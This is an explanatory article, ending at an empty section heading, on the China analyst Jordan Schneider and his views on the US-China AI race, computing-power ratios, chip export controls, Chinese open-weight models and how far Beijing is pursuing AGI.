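# Jordan Schneider on the US-China AI race and cooperation with China

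## Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk and the idea of an AI race

Jordan Schneider is a China and technology analyst and the founder and editor-in-chief of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology and US-China relations. He often comments on the American debate over whether the two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work.

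Schneider started learning about China late. He earned a history degree at Yale without attending a single Chinese language class, as he recalled in The Browser's *Browser Interviews*. He then worked as a policy analyst and a macroeconomic analyst for employers including the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, and Bridgewater, a hedge fund. He said he felt "very silly" writing about US-China relations while knowing nothing about China. A serious concussion in 2016 put him on medical leave for a year. In 2017 he moved to Beijing for a master's degree in economics at Peking University's Yenching Academy, which had offered him a free place.

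He also took a job at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In July 2026 he told the writer Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, that he was the third foreigner in a firm of 3,000 people. He said the company assigned him to work on Brazil although he spoke no Portuguese, and that he spent most of his time recording podcasts until his managers found out. Kuaishou later produced Kling, which he considers one of the best video-generating models in the world.

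The podcast began in a Peking University dormitory under the name ChinaEconTalk. An early episode, made when the show joined the Sinica Podcast network, was an interview with the researcher Jeff Ding about China's AI ambitions. According to DigiChina's short profile *Jordan Schneider*, the newsletter at the time carried weekly translations of popular technology articles from the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Schneider returned to the United States when the pandemic began and worked for a time at the Rhodium Group, a research firm. The Yale Daily News (2023) reported that he told a Yale audience seven years passed before he could work on ChinaTalk full time.

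ChinaTalk grew quickly after that. In January 2025 it had 50,000 subscribers and had just hired its first two full-time employees. By the end of that year it had 65,000 subscribers, and each episode drew 10,000 to 15,000 listens, by Schneider's count in ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*. By July 2026 he was calling it "a little think tank", with about five researchers. ChinaTalk tells prospective advertisers that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it. That is a sales pitch, but Schneider does attract prominent guests, including Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who came on the show in 2025.

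### The race framing

American politicians and executives who speak of an AI race with China usually assume that AGI is near, perhaps a few years off, that the first country to reach it will gain a lasting advantage, and that China is trying to get there first. They conclude that the United States must stay ahead.

The idea of an AI race depends mostly on the claim that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. According to this argument, AGI could do the work of AI researchers, so its owner could set it to improve itself at machine speed. It would soon become a superintelligence, far beyond any human mind, and its owner could break into a rival's banks, power grids and encrypted systems at will. This position is usually called decisive strategic advantage. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, describes and rejects this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations'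 *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He argues that a very intelligent machine still needs data and experiments to learn anything new, and that experiments take time.

The policy depends on every link in the chain. If AGI is decades away, a government can wait. If leading brings no lasting advantage, a country that arrives six months late loses only some sales and prestige. Whether China is trying now matters less than it seems, because an advocate of racing can reply that China may start at any moment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would "[wake] up to AGI". People who accept the whole chain can still disagree about how to stay ahead. Some want to deny China chips, while others want to remove regulation at home.

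Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the framing back to 2017, when China's State Council alarmed American defence and technology circles by publishing a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that the United States was unprepared and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Under President Biden, officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and they chose chips as the way to slow China down.

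Company leaders supplied much of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Politicians from both parties use similar language. Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, rather than China, must lead in AI, and at a Senate hearing in May 2025 the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell each spoke of beating China, in remarks collected in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

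Donald Trump's second administration still described AI as a race but defined winning differently. The White House page for its 2025 *AI Action Plan* begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence," but it describes the prize as the largest AI ecosystem and the power to set global standards. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. This is a contest over market share rather than AGI, and the two kinds of race support different policies. An official who fears a Chinese AGI wants to keep American chips out of China, whereas one who wants the world to run on American technology has a reason to sell them there.

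The race framing also serves the interests of some people who use it. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that it would hand the lead to China. Defence contractors cited China when they asked for larger military AI budgets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". These interests do not make the claim of a race false, and the criticism also has financial backers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy and is Transformer's main funder. ChinaTalk has had grants from Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. Schneider writes that he accepts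 only unrestricted funding, which means that donors do not choose his subjects.

The main objection to the framing is that the two countries want different things. Kyle Chan, a China technology fellow at the Brookings Institution, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026): Beijing wants AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices, while the American companies are spending on AGI itself. (To be AGI-pilled is to be convinced that AGI is possible, likely within years, and worth very large investment now.)

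### Terms and dates

Schneider treats compute, meaning the chips and data centres available to train and run AI models, as the best long-run measure of where the two countries stand. The industry often measures compute by electrical power, describing a data centre as 100 megawatts or one gigawatt.

US export controls have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. They reduce the computing power available to China. Chan told Brookings that, in the near term, they make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the American scale. Washington has not applied them consistently. The Trump administration has let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

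An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. R. David Edelman of MIT compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison overstates how open many open-weight models are, since their developers often don't release the training data. But users can keep running a model they have downloaded even if its developer withdraws it, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can cut them off. Most of the best-known open-weight models are now Chinese.

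Schneider's views make most sense beside the events he was responding to:

- **7 October 2022.** The Biden administration issues the first export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Schneider later ranked this seventh among the most important events in US-China relations this century.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and interest in AGI spreads well beyond the specialists.
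- **October 2023.** The US Commerce Department tightens the controls to cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first rules.
- **20 January 2025.** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, on the day of Trump's inauguration. It stands eighteenth in Schneider's ranking.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withholds it from the public. The Trump administration, which had shown little interest in AI safety, begins to restrict releases. A "Mythos-level" model is one of about the same ability.
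- **July 2026.** The Chinese company Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3 and promises to publish its weights. US officials accuse the company of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Reading Schneider's record

ChinaTalk released about a hundred podcast episodes in 2025, and Schneider is a frequent guest elsewhere, so much of the evidence for his views comes from transcripts of conversations. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI generated the transcript of his talk with Mallaby and that it may contain errors. It has "awash" where Schneider says data and clever algorithms will be "a wash", meaning that they will roughly cancel out between the two countries. It also renders ChatGPT as "touchy BT" and, in at least one place, puts the opening of Schneider's answer under Mallaby's name.

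A sentence quoted from Schneider's conversation with Mallaby can look like a conviction when he didn't mean it or was only trying out an argument. At one point he suggested that American banks, shielded by American models, might become the only safe place to keep money. When Mallaby started to rebut him, Schneider had to explain that he was being sarcastic. He had also promised Mallaby beforehand that he would disagree with him strongly, so he sometimes made the Trump administration's case, remarking that he very rarely found himself defending it.

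Schneider's own show presents a different difficulty, because his questions reveal little about what he believes and the answers are his guests'. In 2023 he described his job as "trying to spotlight and interrogate" the best writing on China's emerging technology. An interviewer who does that will challenge both hawks and doves with the other side's questions. For example, Lawfare's page for the episode *AGI and the Future of Warfare* lists as a topic whether work on AGI makes a pre-emptive strike on the United States more likely. The guests who discussed it were Shashank Joshi of the *Economist* and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Lawfare, a national-security publication, distributes the podcast but has no editorial control over it, so its name on an episode does not imply endorsement.

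Contributors' articles cause the most confusion, because other writers cite them as "ChinaTalk". The best-known case is *An anon asks the question*, which ChinaTalk published on 2 April 2025. It stages a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, and gives the Skeptic the better case. Its author is anonymous, and ChinaTalk's index lists no name beside it, though it lists Schneider's beside the pieces he co-wrote that spring. A year earlier, in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, another anonymous contributor, Bit Wise, translated a panel discussion among Chinese policy experts. Schneider runs the publication, so he probably thought both pieces worth reading, but publishing them doesn't show that he agreed with them.

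The safest evidence is therefore what he has published under his own name, followed by points he has made repeatedly and in earnest as a guest. Even in his signed work, he distinguishes what he expects from what he wants. He headed his list of trends for 2026 with the warning "Predictions are NOT endorsements!" Dates also matter, since a remark from 2023 came before both DeepSeek R1 and Mythos.

Schneider addresses three questions in his own statements. Are the United States and China in an AI race, and if so, what would count as winning? How far is China pursuing AGI? And should the United States rely on its lead in compute, or seek an agreement with Beijing under which both governments accept limits?

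## Why he measures the race by computing power

Schneider thinks a country gets ahead in AI by using more of it than its rivals do. When Mallaby asked him on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in July 2026 how far Chinese models trailed American ones, he began with computing power instead, because he expected neither country to keep an advantage in data or algorithms.

Schneider measures the race by computing power because models are easy to copy, but the copies still need chips to run on. A Chinese company can steal a model's weights, imitate its design or take its training data. It can also make its own data, because China has plenty of educated people to label examples. But every answer occupies a chip for a while, so a country with ten times the chips can run roughly ten times as many copies. Schneider cares about this mainly for economic reasons. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded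 the same month, he told his staff that the point of AI is to raise productivity, not to make the AI labs profitable.

He estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much compute as China, counting both the chips each side can make and the cloud computing it can use. He expects this ratio to last about five years. The American lead is smaller because the rest of the world includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, has put the US share of global compute at well over half. If the ratio is 12 to 1, the United States would have at least six or seven times as much as China.

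Schneider's figures for the gap between the best models have varied much more. He put it at 18 months when ChatGPT came out, then nine, then 12, and perhaps six by July 2026. The gap has shrunk again since. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon, was 177.

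Three months may understate the Chinese model's lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. By all these measures, though, the gap is less than a year, and a single release can change it.

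### Counting factories

Schneider is confident about the compute ratio because "you can really just count up the fabs [chip factories] and the tools", he told Mallaby. He compares what TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel will be able to produce with what Huawei and SMIC, the main Chinese chipmaker, can produce.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, in the autumn of 2025, McGuire worked through the comparison with Schneider by multiplying the quality of each side's chips by their quantity. On paper, Huawei's best chip roughly matched a three-year-old Nvidia chip, and Huawei had announced nothing better until late 2027. Nvidia's planned chip for that year would be about 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If Nvidia made seven or eight million of them, Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match it. McGuire calculated that, even with generous assumptions about defects, this would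 take 11 million wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. TSMC makes about 17 million wafers a year for all its customers.

Huawei's actual output was far lower. The US Commerce Department estimated that it could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a Bloomberg report implied about 300,000. Schneider called McGuire's case "very compelling". He added that people who expect China to repeat its success in solar panels and electric cars forget how weak or uninterested its Western competitors were in those industries. In chips, China has to catch up with companies that are attracting huge investment from all over the world.

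McGuire suggested that the gap could be 50-fold, compared with Schneider's estimate of 10- to 13-fold. One likely reason is that Schneider counts access to cloud computing, through which Chinese companies can rent foreign chips that they can't make themselves.

The weak point in the forecast is that a count of factories shows only what China can produce, and what it can buy or rent depends on Washington. McGuire named high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, as China's tightest bottleneck, and warned that exports of memory or chipmaking tools could change his numbers. Schneider accepts that China's access depends on US policy. When his colleague Aqib Zakaria asked whether Chinese labs were getting by on data centres in Malaysia, Schneider said that a rich enough Chinese lab could keep buying compute there "if America keeps letting them".

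### How he came to this view

Schneider told Mallaby that he remembered hearing the compute argument about five years earlier, but in February 2023 he was still asking whether it was true. In the interview *AI Compute 101* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), he asked the researcher Lennart Heim whether algorithms and data might become so good that compute stopped being a constraint. Heim replied that the compute behind leading models had doubled every six months for a decade, but that better algorithms had contributed about as much as compute to progress in image recognition. Schneider was also struck by Stable Diffusion, an image generator that volunteers had improved until it could run on an iPhone. He wondered whether thousands of unpaid programmers might outdo a rich laboratory.

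In 2024 he appeared on The Retort, a podcast on machine learning, in an episode called *How the US could lose (and win!) against China in AI*. The hosts described it as an assessment of the competition America faced in commercialising AI, including from France, so they were already emphasising the sale and use of the technology.

By the end of that year, Schneider had concluded that OpenAI's new reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, strengthened the case for export controls. Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a question which once took a chip one second might now take ten, and that nobody else could use the chip in the meantime. Schneider reasoned that every country would therefore need far more chips to get the same benefit from AI.

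In the same conversation he doubted that American labs could keep their methods secret. Chinese hackers had recently broken into US phone networks in the Salt Typhoon campaign, and he wasn't sure any organisation could protect its secrets from China indefinitely. He suggested the United States should favour research that most benefits whoever has the most chips. His argument to Mallaby 18 months later rested on the same two beliefs, that secrets will leak and that running AI takes hardware.

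### What DeepSeek did and did not change

With R1, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two months, on a small compute budget, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Schneider (2025) rushed out a reply five days after the release, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, explaining that "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected". Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he ran policy research.

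Brundage argued that DeepSeek became efficient out of necessity and would still have preferred more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money had never been a problem but the ban on chips was. Schneider added that if the controls did nothing to limit China, nobody there would want to buy the chips. He then compared a very capable model to the mathematician John von Neumann and said that even if both countries had the same model, "you want a hundred von Neumanns rather than five". For the same reason, he found the Biden administration "somewhat disingenuous" when it defended the controls as a narrow military measure. He thought that the Cold War was decided largely by which side's economy grew faster, and that AI could affect growth in the same way.

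R1 did show that an American lead in models could vanish quickly, which fits Schneider's view that such leads don't last. It was poor evidence about the controls. Heim had pointed out a few weeks earlier that DeepSeek reportedly bought 20,000 Nvidia chips before the rules took effect, and may also have bought some of the substitutes that stayed legal until October 2023. The controls had really been working for little more than a year. (R1 also changed how seriously people in China took AGI, which is a separate question.)

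The best counterargument is that the controls made Chinese engineers better. Brundage conceded that the controls had made DeepSeek's efficiency more likely. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu described how DeepSeek's engineers had gone beneath Nvidia's standard software to control the chips more directly. If such gains let Chinese companies get twice as much out of each chip, a 12-to-1 American advantage would in effect shrink to 6 to 1.

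Two things weaken this argument. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too. Xu, who had no wish to belittle DeepSeek, thought Chinese labs would have got much further without the controls, though nobody can test that. An efficiency gain would have to be very large, and stay secret, to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

Schneider has found a later objection harder to answer. Heim had expected the gap between models to widen again as training came to require millions of chips. In July 2026 Zakaria pointed out that this was the whole theory behind the controls, and that the gap wasn't widening. Schneider answered that compute matters as much to the business as to the training. Moonshot could train an impressive model, but it lacked the chips to serve customers on Anthropic's scale and earn as much.

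The answer is consistent with what he said in 2025, but it makes his position hard to test. If only the use of AI counts, even an excellent Chinese model wouldn't disprove it. The evidence would have to come from productivity or revenue, and so far he has relied mostly on revenue. He told Mallaby that the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax had taken in something like $150 million in a year, which he called "truly pathetic" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic.

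### Selling chips to China

According to the summary of Unsupervised Learning's episode *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race* (2025), Schneider put the Western lead in advanced chips at 10 to 15 times and explained why most experts oppose selling them to China, despite Nvidia's lobbying. He also criticised what the summary calls the "Goldilocks strategy", under which the United States would sell chips good enough to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers but too weak to let them catch up.

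Judging by his remarks elsewhere, he expects it to fail because Beijing doesn't want to be dependent. He told his staff that Beijing sees AI as a normal technology that will spread over many years, so it can tell Alibaba and ByteDance to put up with worse chips until Chinese factories improve. McGuire described how Beijing could avoid dependence even if Nvidia were free to sell. The government could guarantee a buyer for every chip Huawei made and let Nvidia supply the rest, so China would get more compute and Huawei would lose no customers. Schneider replied that Chinese officials had plenty of practice at this, in industries from shipbuilding to electric cars.

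McGuire also warned that if Washington allows only chips slightly better than China's best, Nvidia has a reason to exaggerate how good China's chips are. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said that China was "nanoseconds behind", which Schneider called "patently false".

### What China gains by giving models away

Mallaby suggested that open-weight models were China's answer to the chip controls. By giving away models that are nearly as good as the best, China could take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and leave both companies with less money for research.

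Schneider agreed that this was a serious commercial threat, but he doubted that anyone had planned it. Chinese companies first released their weights because their models were mediocre and nobody would have tried them otherwise. Xi Jinping adopted the policy later, in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. The threat has grown since then. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model had scored 55 on an index of AI ability, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 58.

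Schneider is more doubtful that China will gain lasting influence. Mallaby compared the policy to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China has financed ports and railways abroad. Schneider found the comparison odd. A port ties a country's trade to China for decades, and its owner can charge for using it. A downloaded model creates no such tie, because its users can alter it or replace it next month. By contrast, he said, a country that replaces Nokia's telecoms equipment with Huawei's is stuck with Huawei. He also doesn't think governments that distrust Washington will want to rely on Beijing instead. They have more reason to build their own models, although their best engineers may leave for better-paid American jobs.

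China could create the missing dependence by exporting chips along with its models. Early in 2025 Schneider suggested to Xu that if the world standardised on DeepSeek, and DeepSeek ran well on Huawei's chips, more countries might buy from Huawei. By July 2026 he thought such exports were unlikely because China would need nearly all its chips at home. He joked that nobody would build a data centre in Zambia just so that Zambia would like China. He thought Europe might be an exception, because Chinese companies might earn more there than at home.

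Schneider told his staff that if free models wiped out the American labs' profits, progress would probably slow a little, but the world outside China would still have ten times as many AI agents at work and would no longer be paying OpenAI and Anthropic for them. This is his strongest reply to Mallaby, but it assumes that companies would keep buying chips, which they do partly because they expect AI to make money. When Zakaria asked who would pay for new models if nobody could profit from them, Schneider said only, "I think they'll figure it out." Nathan Lambert, one of the hosts of The Retort, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the future of open models depended more on economics than on ability, and the same may be true of the compute lead.

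Schneider also thinks that Washington could do more to slow Chinese developers. He said US officials hadn't yet put Moonshot on sanctions lists over distillation, sued it or made it illegal for Americans to pay for its services. He had just paid $20 himself to try its Kimi model. Mallaby objected that American companies distil each other's models too. Schneider replied that distillation by a Chinese company is different, just as his brother can take $20 out of his wallet but a stranger on the subway can't.

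Mallaby's other objection was harder to answer. Losing American revenue wouldn't hurt companies that give their models away very much, and sanctions can't undo the release of weights that are already public. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

### If the models were equal

Schneider applied the compute argument to hacking as well. He told Mallaby that even if progress stopped and the next Kimi was exactly as good as Claude, China's Ministry of State Security would still have a tenth as many chips to attack with, or probably a hundredth. The lower figure is well below his estimate for China as a whole, so it makes sense only if the ministry gets a small share of the country's chips.

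As an invented example, suppose that the world's important software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws and that defenders have 12 times as much computing power as attackers. Both sides search at random with the same model, using the same share of their chips. The defenders would have a 12-in-13 chance of finding any given flaw first, so they would be first to about 923 flaws and the attackers to about 77. If the defenders had a hundredfold advantage, the attackers would still be first to about ten.

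Mallaby had made the same point without numbers. After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Seventy-seven open flaws likewise give an attacker many chances to succeed.

The example is too pessimistic in one way, because flaws don't return once they are fixed. Schneider said that security specialists expected two or three awkward years, after which the most important code might be provably secure. Extra chips would shorten that awkward period.

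In other ways the example is too optimistic. It assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it, and they often don't. Lily Ottinger, another of Schneider's colleagues, mentioned serious bugs in Microsoft's code that stayed on a list for eight years before anyone exploited them. A repair can also help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. In a test described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned published repairs to Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users had received the update. More chips would do little to speed up updates or to help institutions without the money or staff to use them, and Schneider said he worried about the central banks of Nigeria and Kenya.

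Schneider's other proposed defence was to let American companies use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before China had anything comparable. That depends on America's lead in models, which he had told Mallaby to worry about less. The lead has roughly halved since he and Mallaby spoke, according to Raschka's figures.

In reply to the IRA point, Schneider said that hacking used to require almost no equipment, but that an attacker who wants to run a powerful model needs a data centre and millions of dollars' worth of chips. He hoped that as models grow, only governments will be able to afford serious attacks. Over ten or twenty years he would prefer the United States to have more compute, which he called "a better hand to have". He left biological weapons to other guests.

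Schneider had argued almost the opposite earlier that month. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xu said that open-weight models were so large that few people could do harm with them. Schneider answered that he could presumably put together twenty smuggled Nvidia chips and "start calling grandmas". Xu thought it would take many more, and mentioned clusters of over 10,000 chips. Zakaria estimated that running Kimi K3 would take about a dozen chips, costing a couple of million dollars, which was close to Schneider's estimate.

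The two remarks are compatible if they refer to different crimes. A gang that wants to defraud pensioners or attack one hospital may need only a few copies of a model, and the global ratio of chips won't stop it. A government trying to break into thousands of banks at once needs many copies, so a 12-to-1 disadvantage in chips would hurt it. Schneider didn't think a gang would even have to own its chips. He reminded Xu that Standard Chartered, a British bank, had helped Iran get around sanctions for years.

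## How far he thinks China is pursuing AGI

A shortage of chips limits what Chinese companies can build, but Schneider says several of their founders openly want AGI. He thinks the country's leaders still see AI as a normal technology, though one frightening event could change their minds.

### Rich founders

Schneider told Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that 15 or 20 Chinese companies were building models, some of them mainly because the boss wanted to. He said Meituan, a food delivery company, makes very good models because its chief executive is rich and thinks AI is cool. Chinese venture funds and large technology companies supply most of the money, since foreign investors have largely left.

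Schneider's main example is Liang Wenfeng, who financed DeepSeek from his hedge fund. In Schneider's summary, Liang tells investors that he is running a science laboratory like the Manhattan Project and that they shouldn't bother him about business models. Schneider compared this to what Demis Hassabis said at DeepMind in about 2015, before he had to help Google put AI summaries into its search engine. Liang hopes to avoid such work by keeping DeepSeek to about 300 people. Schneider thought he might manage it, because investors had put up with Amazon's losses for years.

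DeepSeek has since taken outside money. Irene Zhang, a staff writer at ChinaTalk, said in its *Kimi and Xi* that DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI fund. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself to keep control. Zhang doubted that he had accepted the role of national champion, because he could have taken much more state money.

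### The debate of April 2025

In a staged debate that ChinaTalk published in April 2025, an anonymous author asked separately whether officials, companies and investors were AGI-pilled, because one founder's ambitions don't show what the state wants. A government can spend heavily on AI without expecting AGI within a few years.

The Believer's best evidence about officials came from spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term it had never used before. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system that does many tasks instead of one. The Skeptic pointed out that a couple of months later, an article in the Party's newspaper explained the statement in the second sense. The industry ministry then listed the technology beside the metaverse in a funding round and set a target of data centres with 1,024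 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The Skeptic also compared Chinese and American budgets. Alibaba, which calls AGI its ultimate goal, had promised $52.4 billion over three years for data centres, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 alone. The Bank of China had announced one trillion yuan for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year, but the money also had to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Planned spending on Stargate, an American data-centre project, was $100 billion a year.

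The Believer replied that China would build large clusters if it could get the chips. This is the most important exchange in the debate, because a lack of chips can look just like a lack of ambition. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small data centres, many of them underused. The Skeptic reasoned that anyone who controlled those chips and believed AGI was near would have brought them together. The argument is good but relies on uncertain estimates. Zhang wrote in ChinaTalk's July 2026 forecasts that satellite pictures show where the data centres are but not which chips are inside.

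DeepSeek's success gave the Believer new arguments. Within weeks, Liang had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist who had called AGI's advocates delusional a year earlier, said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. The Skeptic pointed out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at Xi's meeting, and that the government's annual work report then promised "AI+", a plan to use AI in every industry. The author judged the Skeptic's case stronger because the state had no central AGI project and senior officials showed no sign of expecting AGI soon.

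Those figures describe early 2025, when no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. In July 2026 Schneider put Moonshot at $75 billion and, later in the same conversation, at $30 billion. But Anthropic had meanwhile risen from $61.5 billion to about $1 trillion, so the financial gap hasn't clearly narrowed.

The Skeptic's premise that AI was one priority among many for China has weakened more. Thompson (2026) interviewed Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that September in *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan said AI was now by far the technology China's leaders cared about most, though they still valued it mainly for what it could do for other industries.

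### Washington as a model for Beijing

Schneider's own position in July 2026 was close to the Skeptic's, but he didn't expect it to stay true. He told Sheehan and Kevin Xu in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the Politburo was not AGI-pilled, but "People can't be, until they are". He meant that officials come to believe in powerful AI only when something happens to them, not by reading about it.

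He was thinking of Washington, where the Trump administration wanted as little AI regulation as possible until the spring of 2026. Schneider thinks its officials didn't believe the warnings. Many of the people who built the technology had read science fiction about superhuman machines and expected something strange, but the officials disliked regulation and took advice from the investor Marc Andreessen, who told them not to worry.

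Then Anthropic announced Mythos, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of the banks to warn them. Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies so they could fix their software, under what it called Project Glasswing. Within months the administration had temporarily forced another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, offline and was deciding which customers could try OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release.

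Schneider told Mallaby that someone who had read every White House email beforehand would have found no hint of this. An analyst who has read every Chinese policy document should be modest about predicting what Beijing will do after a similar shock. He recalled how fast China went from dismissing Covid to locking down cities. For AI, he imagined a shock in which a Chinese model accidentally published secret Party documents.

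One weakness in the comparison with Washington is that China already has a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which tests models before release and talks to the companies constantly. The Trump administration had to improvise because a private company had started Glasswing and nobody knew which agency was in charge. Xu therefore thought a Mythos-level model would disrupt Chinese policy less than it had American policy. Schneider's theory is also hard to disprove, since continued disbelief in Beijing could be explained by saying the shock hadn't come yet.

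### The study session

Schneider describes Chinese policy from 2018 to 2025 as "kind of like benign neglect" and says officials mainly cared whether models would talk about Tiananmen. Sheehan remembers 2023 as stricter. Companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote their first rules for chatbots, and companies still spend many hours on compliance tests. Most of that testing concerns political content, so Schneider is right about what worried officials, but "neglect" is too strong.

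He thinks China's leaders began to pay more attention in 2026, and his main evidence was a Politburo study session "about AGI". He seems to have had the date and subject wrong. On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first session on AI since 2018, which covered AI's development and supervision. Xi told his colleagues to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The official list of sessions, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, has no other session on AI up to the end of April 2026.

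Schneider may have meant a January 2026 session on "future industries", which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates. Or he may have meant a session on AI that Premier Li held the next month for the State Council, China's cabinet, which Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) describes.

The mistake matters because a Politburo session on AGI would have been good evidence against his claim that the Politburo isn't AGI-pilled. He is still right that attention grew. The State Council heard another briefing on AI on 29 June and called for better governance and more support, according to China Daily's *Political Lens 2026-06-30* (2026).

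### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), a speech on building a fair system of global AI governance, he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think.

Schneider thought nearly everything in the speech followed from seeing AI as a normal technology. On that view, China should make AI as cheap as possible and export it like its other goods. His colleague Aqib Zakaria added that Americans hear a contradiction when Xi asks for AI to be both open and secure, but that Beijing thinks of the internet, which can spread everywhere as long as cybersecurity is good.

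Schneider distrusted the promise of openness. The speech reminded him of Xi's 2017 appearance at Davos, where he presented China as open for business. Within weeks, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile-defence system. Schneider also noticed that Xi had left himself room to change course. Xi called for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always stay under human control. Xi ended with an old saying that the wise adapt to circumstances, which Zhang traced to a record of court debates from 81 BC over state control of the salt and iron industries.

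Schneider called the safety passage perhaps the most interesting in the speech, but Xi had said much of it before. At the 2025 study session, Xi had asked for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and had said that AI must be controllable. The speech is therefore weak evidence that Xi had become more worried. Schneider also admitted to his staff that Xi and the regulators might be right, and that "maybe everyone's just freaking out too much".

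### Whether Beijing will close its open models

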